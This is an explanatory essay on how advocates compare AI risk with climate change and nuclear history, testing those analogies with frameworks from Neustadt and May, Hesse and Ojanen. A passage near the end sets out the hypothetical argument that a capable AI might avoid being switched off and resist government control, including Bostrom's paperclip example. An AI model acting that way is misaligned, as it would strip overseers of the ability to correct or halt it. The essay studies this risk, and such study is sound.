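# Comparisons with climate change and other slow-building risks in arguments for AI policy

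## What is an argument from analogy, and what is a slow-building risk?

People who want governments to act on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with climate change. They argue that scientists warned of warming for decades, governments acted late, and the world is now suffering from the delay. Experts can see dangers coming from AI too, they say, so governments should act sooner this time. The head of Google's AI unit and newspaper columnists have made this argument. Toggweiler (2026) also makes it in *Die Fehler beim Klimawandel dürfen wir bei der KI nicht wiederholen* ("We must not repeat the mistakes of climate change with AI"), counting 75 years of warnings about the climate.

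In an argument from analogy, someone points out that two cases are alike in some respects and concludes that what is true of the first is also true of the second. Philosophers call the familiar case the source and the new one the target. Climate change is one of many sources that people have used in analogies for AI (Maas's survey *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies), and a source need not be a risk that the world has failed to govern. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, start from nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, which they say the world has managed to govern, and conclude that it must now do the same for AI.

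### A sentence taken apart

In October 2023, about a week before the British government's summit on AI safety, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told The Guardian that the international community took "too long to coordinate an effective global response" to climate change, and that people are living with the consequences. He concluded that "we can't afford the same delay with AI."

The source case here is the diplomatic record on climate, more than the climate itself, and the target case is the governing of AI. Hassabis states one similarity, that both are major global challenges. His argument also depends on three unstated ones: experts can see the danger in advance, no country can deal with it alone, and waiting makes the harm larger or harder to undo. He concludes that delay will do damage with AI because it did damage with climate.

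The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes the general form of an argument from analogy. The arguer starts from known similarities between the source and the target, notes a further fact about the source, and infers that the same, or nearly the same, is true of the target. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the arguer may want to show that it is probable or only that it deserves serious consideration. Hassabis's remark needs only the weaker kind of support as a reason to start discussing rules for AI, but it needs much more as a forecast that late rules will do harm on the scale of late climate policy.

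In the same interview, Hassabis also concluded that governments should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for them. That is a separate argument, because a reader could agree that governments should hurry but still reject the panel. Hassabis himself said that none of the regulatory analogies for AI was "directly applicable". Later, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (February 2025), he cited weak cooperation on climate as a bad sign for international rules on AI.

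Each of these conclusions depends on something different.

| What Hassabis concludes about AI | What has to be alike for it to hold |
|---|---|
| Governments cannot afford to wait | Waiting makes the harm larger or harder to undo |
| They should begin with a body like the IPCC | Governments need a shared account of the evidence, and scientists are able to give one |
| International rules will be hard to get | Countries have similar reasons to hold back from cooperating |

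The urgency of a risk also doesn't determine what kind of institution should handle it. In July 2026 Hassabis was still urging speed, but he proposed a global watchdog under American leadership, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### How to test an analogy

The Harvard historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May set out a procedure for comparing present situations with past ones in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book for officials who use history under pressure. Donato (2024) summarises it in *A Framework for Foresight*. Before debating what to do, officials write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody brings up a past case, they list the similarities and differences between it and the present situation. May's rule of thumb was that anyone who could not name at least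 three of each should keep talking. Officials should also ask what new evidence would change their minds about a presumption.

The book's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped turn Kennedy against a hasty strike. They also considered parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but dropped them. A strike on Cuba would have differed from Pearl Harbor in many ways, but it would also have been an attack without warning, which was the moral objection.

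Listing the likenesses and differences is only a start. Subtracting the differences from the likenesses doesn't measure the strength of the argument, because a likeness can be real and still have nothing to do with the conclusion. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would infer from the shared rules that line segments of equal length do too.

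Some comparisons of AI with climate change rely on irrelevant similarities. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) introduces both as human-caused and frightening. That description is fair, but neither similarity bears on whether governments should act early. For example, waiting to deal with an approaching asteroid would be a mistake even though nobody caused it.

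The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that an analogy should carry a feature over from one case to another only if, in the first case, that feature is causally linked to the similarities the arguer cites. This is too strict as a general rule, because it would rule out analogies in mathematics, but it works well for policy. To test Hassabis's comparison this way, we would first ask why delay on climate did so much harm, and then look for the same cause in AI. If the reason is that greenhouse gas accumulates in the atmosphere and stays there, someone has to show what accumulates in the case of AI.

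A difference between climate change and AI can also weaken one argument from the analogy without weakening another. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, calls climate change a failure of will and AI a failure of knowledge, and adds that only a failure of will responds to pressure. If this is right, it would weaken the argument that AI campaigners can copy climate campaigners, since pressure cannot produce a technical answer that nobody has. It would not weaken the case for starting early, and would perhaps strengthen it, because research takes time.

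Hassabis's own claims can also be sorted into known, unclear and presumed. The slow pace of climate diplomacy is known. In 2023 it was unclear when AI that could escape human control would arrive, and Hassabis then thought it was a long way off. He presumed that early rules would make such systems safer.

### What nuclear history offers in spite of the differences

An analogy can be useful even when the two things compared differ in a major way, though critics often dismiss one on that ground alone. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University searched academic databases and the web for works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI, and selected 43. Some look at the first years after the discovery of fission, others at strategy between rival powers, international institutions or domestic safety rules. These works regularly acknowledge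 that the two technologies differ greatly, because AI is software, private companies dominate it, and no event like Hiroshima has given governments a common view of the danger. Even so, Hatz identifies three uses for the comparison that don't require the technologies to be closely alike.

An analogy can supply concepts. Cold War strategists developed detailed theories of deterrence and stability that researchers can adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state does not try to gain dominance through superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) because its rivals could attack the computing infrastructure behind the attempt. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of arms races with models of patent races. In the combined model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages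 the racers to deploy immature systems sooner.

Nuclear history also offers warnings for AI policy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have taken control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the refusal to a suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance, and they expect rivals to reject any AI treaty that locks in one country's lead. Ord draws a different warning from the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its security. He warns that an AI developer who relies on secrecy to stay ahead and puts off safety work until the last moment will probably find rivals close behind and have little time left for that work.

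Old proposals also widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. In the 1940s, Niels Bohr and the American officials behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that nations give up control of atomic energy to an international organisation. International control of AI is harder to dismiss when people know that such figures seriously proposed it for atomic energy. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea for new technologies.

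Hatz documents how scholars use the nuclear analogy, but its popularity doesn't make it sound. The selection also favors people who find the analogy useful, because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, and people who think nuclear history has nothing to teach are unlikely to base recommendations on it. The bold proposals of the 1940s mostly failed, so they show that people can conceive of such policies but are little evidence that the policies would work. Still, Hatz's main point also applies to climate. Hassabis's remark about delay can be useful as a warning even if no climate institution would suit AI.

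Hatz adds that for warnings, the differences between the cases are also a source of insight, and psychology helps explain how. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. People who match two cases in this way begin to notice what Gentner calls "alignable differences", which are differences at the matching points.

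Comparing uranium with computer chips shows the effect. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, compare them because each is a physical input, and a government could control what people make from it by controlling the input. Nuclear inspectors could rely on radioactivity, but chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect. A trained model's weights are also a file of numbers that can leak, a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. A regulator can use these differences, unlike the fact that uranium is a metal, to work out what a scheme for controlling chips would have to add.

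### Slow-building risks

Climate change and AI are supposed to be alike mainly in how their dangers develop over time. A slow-building risk is a danger that people foresee but neglect as it grows over years, because the worst harm comes later. The neglect has an ordinary explanation: people now bear the burden of prevention, and most of the benefit goes to people later.

Two better-known terms have similar meanings. A "gray rhino", from Michele Wucker's 2016 book of that name, is a highly probable, high-impact threat that people neglect despite its being in plain view. A "predictable surprise", from Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins's *Predictable Surprises* (2004), is an event that catches an organisation unprepared even though its leaders had all the information they needed to foresee it. Typically, the leaders know the problem is getting worse but put off a remedy that costs money now.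 This is very close to a slow-building risk, except that a predictable surprise is an event, and nobody can be certain it will happen until it does.

The term "gray rhino" fits AI less well, because a gray rhino has to be highly probable, and people dispute how probable an AI catastrophe is. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds such AI this decade. Others think these fears are overblown. Calling AI a gray rhino assumes that Irving and MIRI are right. "Slow-building risk" assumes less, but it may not fit either, because if the danger never comes, people will have feared it without foreseeing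 it.

### The two cases in brief

Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, and much of it stays there for centuries. Warming therefore depends more on total emissions to date than on any single year's. If the world halved its emissions tomorrow, warming would slow but continue.

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level, but it set no binding limits for each country. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did set binding limits, but only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country sets its own pledge. The delay Hassabis had in mind is the 23 years between the first treaty and the third, during which the stock of greenhouse gases kept growing.

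With AI, the word "risk" covers several dangers. People may misuse it, for example to help make biological weapons or carry out crippling cyberattacks, both of which were on the 2023 summit's agenda. Developers may also lose control of it. Hassabis, in Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*, says that as systems become more autonomous, they become more useful but also more likely to do things their designers never intended. The most extreme form of this worry is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI can also cause gradual social harm, in which people slowly lose work, trustworthy information or a say in decisions as institutions hand more over to machines, without any single disaster.

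Gradual harm from AI looks most like climate change, since it accumulates and no single step seems serious enough to oppose. Misuse can do its damage in one attack. Loss of control is the hardest to classify because the capabilities behind it grow over years, as emissions do, but the harm might arrive all at once. MIRI's researchers also would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two of their writing.

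## Who has compared AI with climate change, and what did they ask for?

Since 2023, scientists, company heads, diplomats and columnists have compared AI with climate change, usually to ask for something. Most of their requests are to give AI the same priority as climate change, act earlier than governments did on climate, set up a new institution, or build a mass movement. They disagree about whether AI ranks alongside climate change or above it.

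### Hinton's interview of May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in spring 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he said he didn't want to "devalue" climate change, which he also called a huge risk, but he thought AI "might end up being more urgent". He said it is easy to recommend what to do about climate change, because "you just stop burning carbon" and eventually things will be okay, but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do."

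These remarks make different points. An unclear remedy makes a problem harder but not more urgent. Hinton gave a reason for urgency in the same interview, when he said that the danger was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now". If a danger is near and nobody knows the solution, the search for one has to start at once. He did not say that AI would do more damage than warming, though Fortune gave Daniel's article the headline *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (2023).

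Hinton used the comparison with climate change to tell the public how worried to be about AI, but he drew no lessons from climate policy. Thousands of people, including Elon Musk, had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful systems. Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and told CNN that if the United States stopped, China wouldn't. He wanted developers to carry on but to "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe", as Daniel quotes from a tweet posted on the same day as the climate interview. He meant comparable to the money spent on building AI, not to climate spending. Taken literally, that was still a very large demand.

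### The extinction statement leaves climate out

At the end of the same month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. They called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The statement doesn't mention climate change, although Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming, also signed it.

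In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, explained the organisers' choice of comparisons. He said that people should be having the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb, and that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19. He also said that the world had "successfully cooperated" to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that AI needed the same level of effort.

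Hendrycks also told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that the statement was so short because a single sentence could unite scientists who disagreed about the likeliest dangers and the best remedies. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), he told The New York Times that the organisers had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". But brevity can't explain why the statement left out climate change, which would have added only two words, and the press release gives no reason for the omission.

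The statement is about extinction, which few climate scientists expect from warming, and this may be why it leaves out climate change. Mentioning climate change would also have weakened Hendrycks's point about cooperation, because nobody in 2023 could have presented climate diplomacy as a model of success.

When the organisers posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, readers offered their own guesses about why it left out climate change. One commenter under *Statement on AI Extinction* was surprised by the omission, because climate seemed to be the one major risk that the world was handling well. This reader argued that it would not be very reassuring if governments gave AI only as much attention as they give to future pandemics. Others thought the omission was shrewd. They said that many people would refuse to put AI on a par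 with climate change, and that in the United States the left would think the comparison belittled climate change, while the right would conclude that AI risk was equally fake.

One reader defended the choice on substance, arguing that fewer people and firms are involved in AI than in burning fuel, and that in many scenarios the harm comes abruptly, so AI is more like nuclear or biological weapons. Another asked about the ozone layer, and someone replied that this comparison would make AI sound trivially easy to deal with, because substitutes for the harmful chemicals already existed and governments had to regulate only a couple of hundred factories. None of these readers spoke for the organisers, and their predictions about how the public would react were guesses, but the exchange does show that they expected the choice of comparison to matter a great deal.

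*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published a day later, still criticized the signatories for leaving out catastrophic climate change, which it said had "very likely already begun."

McKibben drew the comparison with climate change that the statement had avoided. He had warned about warming in *The End of Nature* in 1989, and about AI in another book some two decades before the statement. He told O'Brien that because the world had ignored those early climate warnings, people ought to think hard about AI "before it's all a done deal". This asks for less than the statement he had signed, since a government can think about AI early without giving it the same priority as nuclear war.

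### Hassabis and Guterres put the two side by side

In May 2023 Hassabis signed a statement that compared AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and by October he was comparing it with climate change. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, which reproduces much of The Guardian's report, quotes his call for the world to treat AI's dangers "as seriously as other major global challenges", with climate change as his example. His remark about delay, discussed above, came right after this call. He also called for speed and for a panel like the IPCC, so he made three of the four requests in one short interview.

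In that interview, Hassabis treated climate diplomacy as a failure not to be repeated and the scientific panel, the IPCC, as a success to copy. The two views are compatible but somewhat in tension, because the IPCC dates from 1988 and governments had its reports throughout the delay he regretted.

Hassabis's request for speed was also milder than The Guardian's summary that the world "must act immediately". He said that the AI systems of the day posed no such risk, but that the next few generations might, once they could plan and remember. He argued that "we can see the path there, so we should be discussing it now". Starting a discussion takes little effort, so even a modest chance that he was right about the path would have justified it.

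United Nations University's 2024 commentary *Aligning AI and Climate Governance* reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named two issues as needing top priority from world leaders: the climate crisis and the unchecked development of AI. This is hardly an analogy in the strict sense, since Guterres put both at the top of the same agenda without inferring anything about AI from the history of climate change. The word "unchecked" implies that the danger lies in a lack of oversight, and the UN can offer to arrange oversight. In 2023 he had announced an advisory body of 38 experts on AI, and by 2024 UN members were negotiating a non-binding digital pact whose draft included a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue.

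Once AI and climate change share an agenda, people can also use one issue to serve the other. The United Nations University commentary is mostly about what AI governance could do for the climate. It suggests, for instance, that the new panel report on the carbon and water footprints of large language models. Hassabis and McKibben, by contrast, wanted the experience of climate change to help with AI.

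### In 2026, beside climate change or above it

The comparison spread through opinion journalism in 2026, and many of the writers who used it complained that AI was being neglected. An April column in the Taipei Times (2026) argued that the world had worried about inflation and geopolitics since the 1970s when it should have worried about the climate. The columnist thought the mistake was happening again, and gave the example that the top trending Google search in the United States in 2025 was "Charlie Kirk", when people should arguably have been thinking about AI.

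In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, written for The Ethics Centre in Australia, Stéphane Chatonsky (2026) argues that humanity has identified two "civilisation-scale risks", climate change and the loss of control over AI, but takes only the first seriously. Chatonsky is a company director who invests in and advises Australian AI firms. For climate change, he lists the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars of spending, and rules that require listed Australian companies to disclose their climate risks. For the loss of control over AI, he counts some underfunded national institutes, voluntary commitments by AI companies, and a research community small enough to fit in one conference hall.

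Hassabis and McKibben used climate policy as an example of failure. Chatonsky grants that none of it is enough, but he holds it up as an achievement that AI policy should match. Both views can be true, since a response can be large and still late, but they lead to different advice. A reader who sees climate policy as a failure will want to do something else for AI. Chatonsky, who sees it as an achievement, wants to copy it and proposes an "Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence" under UN sponsorship.

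His inventory shows that the two responses differ enormously in size, but that difference is weaker evidence that people take AI less seriously than they should. Cutting emissions means replacing power stations, vehicles and furnaces worldwide, and nobody has shown that controlling AI would cost nearly as much. The lack of a treaty and safety tests is better evidence, because a government can require tests without spending hundreds of billions.

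Chatonsky also declines to say which risk is greater overall. He considers climate change the stronger known risk, while AI is more uncertain but has a worse potential outcome, might arrive sooner, and would be harder to reverse. He wants governments to treat climate as "the urgent certainty" and AI as a "high-stakes prevention bet".

Ten weeks later, The Spectator Australia made the comparison without such reserve in *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026). The columnist accepts that climate change is real, will cost trillions and, on a World Health Organization estimate, will cause 250,000 additional deaths a year, but does not believe it will wipe out humanity. The article compares this with the odds of disaster that AI experts give. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance that things go really badly at 25%, and Hinton has used figures of 10% and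 20%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer was 14.4% and the median 5%. The columnist argues that even a one-in-twenty chance of losing everybody "very soon" is worse than losing a great many people over decades.

The argument is less precise than its numbers make it look. Amodei's 25% covers things going very badly, which needn't mean that everyone dies, but the columnist contrasts it with the absence of any climatologist who gives one-in-four odds that nobody will be alive in 2040. By the end of the article, the columnist attributes the one-in-four estimate to "the people who built AI", although the other figures quoted are all lower. The columnist is willing to rest the case on the median instead of the 25%, but the case still depends on the claim of "very soon", and none of the quoted figures comes with a date.

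The article's headline ranks AI above climate change, but its request to editors is surprisingly small. "I am asking for proportion", the columnist writes, meaning at least as much coverage for AI as for a three-week heatwave. In an admittedly unscientific count of one weekend's press, the columnist found 156 articles about hosepipe bans and a few paragraphs about a Russian drone that chose its own target and killed three civilians at a Ukrainian petrol station.

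Hopkins, who like Hinton contrasts a failure of will with a failure of knowledge, also ranks AI first, but for another reason. Over a weekend in September 2026, he called AI a bigger priority than climate change, and then narrowed the claim. He wrote that arguing over which danger is bigger is a waste of time because the real difference is timing. In his view, AI is developing faster than laws and institutions can keep up, and the decisions of the next few years could shape how people handle every other problem, including climate change. Putting AI first might therefore even help the climate. His argument depends on early decisions about AI being hard to undo, and it mostly fails if governments can correct them later.

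These writers disagree less about the facts than their headlines suggest. Nearly all would accept that harm from climate change is more certain and that harm from AI might be worse or come sooner. Hinton and Hopkins rank the risks by how soon they could cause harm, and The Spectator Australia's columnist ranks them by their worst outcome, and both methods put AI first. Ranking by certainty would put climate change first, as Chatonsky does when he calls it the stronger known risk.

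The complaint that AI was neglected soon began to look out of date. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the climate journalist Andy Revkin told his readers that they needed to "dig in on this", whether their concern was "climate change or political change or whatever". By 12 October, The Star had run an article by Chico Harlan headlined "The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI." Its summary said that AI had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation".

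On the same day, the climate futurist Alex Steffen published a more cautious comparison, *Is AI digital coal?* (Steffen, 2026). He hypothesizes that the AI crisis is "similar in nature" to the climate crisis. In both, he sees hidden and rapid escalation of risk, political attempts to deny the risk and stall action, and then a sudden recognition that the future will not resemble the past. He thinks "digital coal" might go too far, and he says the two cases differ in that people in the AI business talk up the worst cases, which oil companies never did.

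Steffen wants people to use the methods of climate foresight to prepare their own lives for what AI may do, or in his word to "ruggedize". He doesn't ask governments for anything. His advice is closer to adaptation than to prevention, which fits his work teaching workshops on personal climate strategy. It also differs from the four usual requests, and a person can follow it while expecting all four to fail.

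### What each request takes from climate change

| Request | Who made it | What climate change contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal priority | Hassabis, Guterres, Chatonsky; The Spectator Australia, for press coverage | A standard for how seriously to take a danger |
| Earlier action | McKibben, Hassabis | An example of costly delay |
| A new institution | Hassabis, Chatonsky | The IPCC as a model |
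| A mass movement | Hopkins and Revkin, in a weak form | A public already used to worrying about a global danger |

Attention and money are limited, so a government or newspaper could meet a request for equal priority by taking some away from climate change. The other requests don't have this drawback. The people who rank AI higher seem to know this and are quick to deny wanting it. Hinton would not "devalue" climate change, Hopkins says it should not take a back seat, and The Spectator Australia's columnist isn't asking anyone to stop writing about it. McKibben didn't need such a disclaimer, because governments can learn from their delay on climate change without taking anything away from it.

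The call for a mass movement is the weakest of the four. Hopkins wants more public urgency and Revkin wants his readers to inform themselves, but neither tells people to organise or march. In *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, the climate journalist Amy Westervelt (2026) objects to "supposedly sensible" people who have told her all her life that some catastrophe is inevitable, first nuclear war, then climate change and "now the AI takeover". She considers all of these avoidable "if we simply make different choices", and she finds the moderates who preach resignation more galling than the pundits who tell people to stop being alarmist. Her argument would help a movement, because people who believe that nothing can be done have no reason to join one.

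The Spectator Australia's columnist suggests why an AI movement might be harder to build than a climate one. Climate change gives ordinary people villains and small jobs to do, such as recycling or fitting a heat pump, but individuals can do nothing similar about superintelligence. The columnist also argues that people are "calibrated for the slow, certain threat" and so miss a fast and uncertain one. This is nearly the reverse of the usual account of slow-building risks, in which people neglect a danger because it is slow, and the decades of delay on climate are evidence against the columnist's claim. The point about small jobs is stronger. It may help to explain why ControlAI, the one campaign group the article praises, focuses on legislators. The group has three full-time policy advisers briefing the British parliament, and since December 2024 it has gathered 125 signatories from several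 parties for a statement that recognises the extinction risk and calls for binding regulation.

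## How alike are the two problems in timing, causes and evidence?

Writers who rank AI against climate change mostly compare how bad the harm would be and how soon it would come. Whether a lesson from climate policy applies to AI also depends on other attributes, such as how many people cause the problem and whether anyone can measure it. Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, compares the two risks on eight such attributes. Ojanen objects that people group climate change, infrastructure and new technologies together as "long-term problems" without asking how they differ in space and time.

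### The eight attributes

The entries in this table are a reading of the wider evidence in Ojanen's terms, not Ojanen's own scores.

| Attribute | What it covers | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific certainty | How well experts understand the danger | High on the cause, lower on speed and amount | Low; experts dispute the danger itself |
| Spatiality | Where the causes and harms lie | Both are worldwide | A few developers, many users, possibly worldwide harm |
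| Temporality | When the harm comes | Now, and growing for centuries | Some now; the worst within years, later or never |
| Linearity | Whether effects grow in step with their cause | Warming roughly does; damage may jump | No known proportion |
| Path dependence | How far early choices narrow later ones | Strongly | Probably strongly, once institutions rely on AI |
| Accountability | Whether anyone can trace harm to those responsible | Possible for a country's emissions, hard for a single flood | Easier for a misused model, hard for slow social change |
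| Capacity to address | Whether the tools and institutions exist | Largely | Few institutions, no proven method of control |
| Costs | What prevention costs | High, because energy systems need replacing | Low for tests, possibly very high for a halt |

The two problems differ most in scientific certainty. The book chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* notes that scientists agree climate change is real but still disagree about its speed and amount. It calls the effects of AI "unknowable", because anyone who could predict a future invention in detail could probably build it right away. This is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts, but it doesn't rule out planning. Climate projections also depend on future inventions, such as cheaper batteries, and governments use them to plan by working through several possible futures.

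Because the cause of climate change is certain, it is possible to measure how much each country contributes. According to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), China produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions, the United States 13% and India 8%. Diplomats can argue over these shares even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. When somebody misuses an AI model, investigators can often find out which company built it. But if thousands of employers each hand a little more work to machines, nobody is obviously responsible for any resulting harm.

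Because warming rises roughly in step with total emissions, scientists can work out how much more the world can emit before it passes a given temperature, and governments can use that figure as a budget. CSIRO puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, and at 1,035 billion tonnes for 2°C. Nobody can say how many more AI models, or how much more computing power, would bring the world to a comparable limit.

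Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make later ones harder. A coal-fired power station built this year may burn coal for decades, because its owners want their money back. A company that replaces its trainees with AI may have no experienced staff to return to ten years later. Both problems share this tendency, although the evidence for it in AI is mostly reasoning rather than the long experience available for climate change.

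The two problems also differ in what people can do about them. Between 2016 and 2025, 40 economies cut their fossil emissions significantly while growing, up from 22 in the decade before. These countries produce only 26% of the world's fossil emissions, but they show that emissions can fall without ending growth. There is no comparable record of reducing the risks of AI. The institutions for AI are also much less developed, as an inventory published by The Ethics Centre shows. Addressing AI risk looks cheaper than cutting emissions as long as governments require only tests and reports. That would not hold for a long halt, because people would give up whatever the next systems could have done for medicine or incomes.

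### Is climate change the harder long-term problem?

Ojanen finds a clearer conflict between generations over climate change than over AI, and infers that climate change might be the harder long-term problem. Many of the people who will benefit most from today's emission cuts are not yet born. If dangerous AI arrives within ten years, most of the people who make sacrifices for precautions will also be protected by them.

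Research on climate politics supports the first half of this. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026) identify time inconsistency and credible commitment as a persistent problem in their review of the field, *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*. Time inconsistency means that a government has good reason to promise a policy now but also to drop it when the costs come due. A minister who promises net-zero emissions by 2050 will have left office long before anyone can check, whereas a promise to test AI models next year can be checked next year.

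However, AI may not count as a long-term problem. Eike Düvel of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology defines such problems as complex issues with bad outcomes that are foreseeable, avoidable and far off, but AI's worst outcomes might be close and experts don't agree that they are foreseeable. AI could therefore look like the easier long-term problem simply because it fits the definition less well, which is no reason to expect that governments will find it easier to solve.

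A short deadline can make policy harder to get right. In the 23 years before the Paris Agreement, governments tried one design and replaced it when it failed. The delay did harm, but the world can still change course. If governments have only a few years to act on AI, they may not have time for a second attempt.

AI may also involve a conflict between generations that is harder to see. If humans went extinct, future people would never get to live, and they have no more say over AI than over coal. Among people alive today, interests differ with age. A seventy-five-year-old who hopes that AI will find a treatment for dementia has a reason to want AI developed quickly, while a six-year-old has many more years to lose if something goes wrong. Ojanen is right that the conflict is plainer with climate change, and that matters in politics, but a plain conflict is only one of the things that make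 a problem hard.

### Measurement, the number of culprits and resistance

Some differences deserve more weight than one attribute in a list of eight would get. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air is a single physical quantity that anyone with the right instrument can measure. It will reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, by CSIRO's figures, 54% above the pre-industrial level. Scientists have also been making climate projections long enough to compare old ones with the temperatures that followed. The people who built the early models and separated human influence from natural variation shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in physics.

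Much of the remaining uncertainty about the climate concerns what people will do. The climate scientist Kate Marvel, quoted in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that she knows which physical laws every water droplet must obey, and that "there is no equivalent for human beings". For AI, the behaviour of both people and machines is uncertain.

There is no agreed measure of how dangerous AI is. Researchers test models' abilities instead, and the scores can rank models without showing how much better one is than another, let alone how much more dangerous. An able model with good safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without them. AI campaigners therefore lack the kind of evidence that climate campaigners have had since the 1950s, a rising curve widely accepted as a measure of the problem.

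AI is the easier problem in one respect, because fewer actors cause it. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with a parallel build-up in China. The list is loose, since it includes Apple and Tesla, but even a list several times as long would be much shorter than a list of the world's emitters, which would include everyone who drives, farms or heats a home. If China and the United States stopped burning fossil fuels, more than half of the world's fossil emissions would continue.

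Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, has drawn a similar contrast between nuclear weapons, which a few powerful actors control, and climate change, which results from everyone's choices. AI falls in between, because few can build the most capable systems but more or less anyone can use them. A government that wants to control what gets built therefore has far fewer parties to regulate than a climate regulator does, though the companies and their governments may have no reason to cooperate.

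Unlike carbon dioxide, an AI system might react to policy. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh sets out the standard argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so a very capable AI might avoid being switched off even without malice towards people. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips gets rid of humans because they might deactivate it.

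A thought experiment can show that something is possible but not that it is likely, and real systems may never pursue one goal as single-mindedly as the paperclip machine does. If the argument is even partly right, though, the analogy with climate change fails in an important respect, because an AI system might itself resist governments' attempts to control it. When a carbon tax turns out to be too low, a government can raise it. Oil companies may have prepared to oppose the increase, and AI policy faces human opposition of that sort too, but the atmosphere does nothing to prevent the correction.

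### What a two-year delay does

The difference in speed is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that governments put off their climate policies for two years and then make exactly the cuts they would have made anyway. The delay adds two years of emissions at today's rate. CSIRO projects 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2026, counting both fossil fuels and land use, so the extra comes to about 87 billion tonnes. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C:

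0.087 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.04°C

The carbon budgets above give nearly the same result. The budget for 2°C is 885 billion tonnes larger than the one for 1.5°C, which implies 0.56°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, or 0.05°C for the delay. This figure is a little higher mainly because the budgets also account for warming from other gases. Nobody would feel a difference of 0.04°C, but those two years of emissions would use up more than half of the remaining 1.5°C budget.

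For AI, the best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks what it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which an AI should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. The length is the time that a human expert would need, not the time that the AI takes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. Two years contain 24 ÷ 3.6, or about 6.7, such doublings:

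2^6.7 ≈ 100

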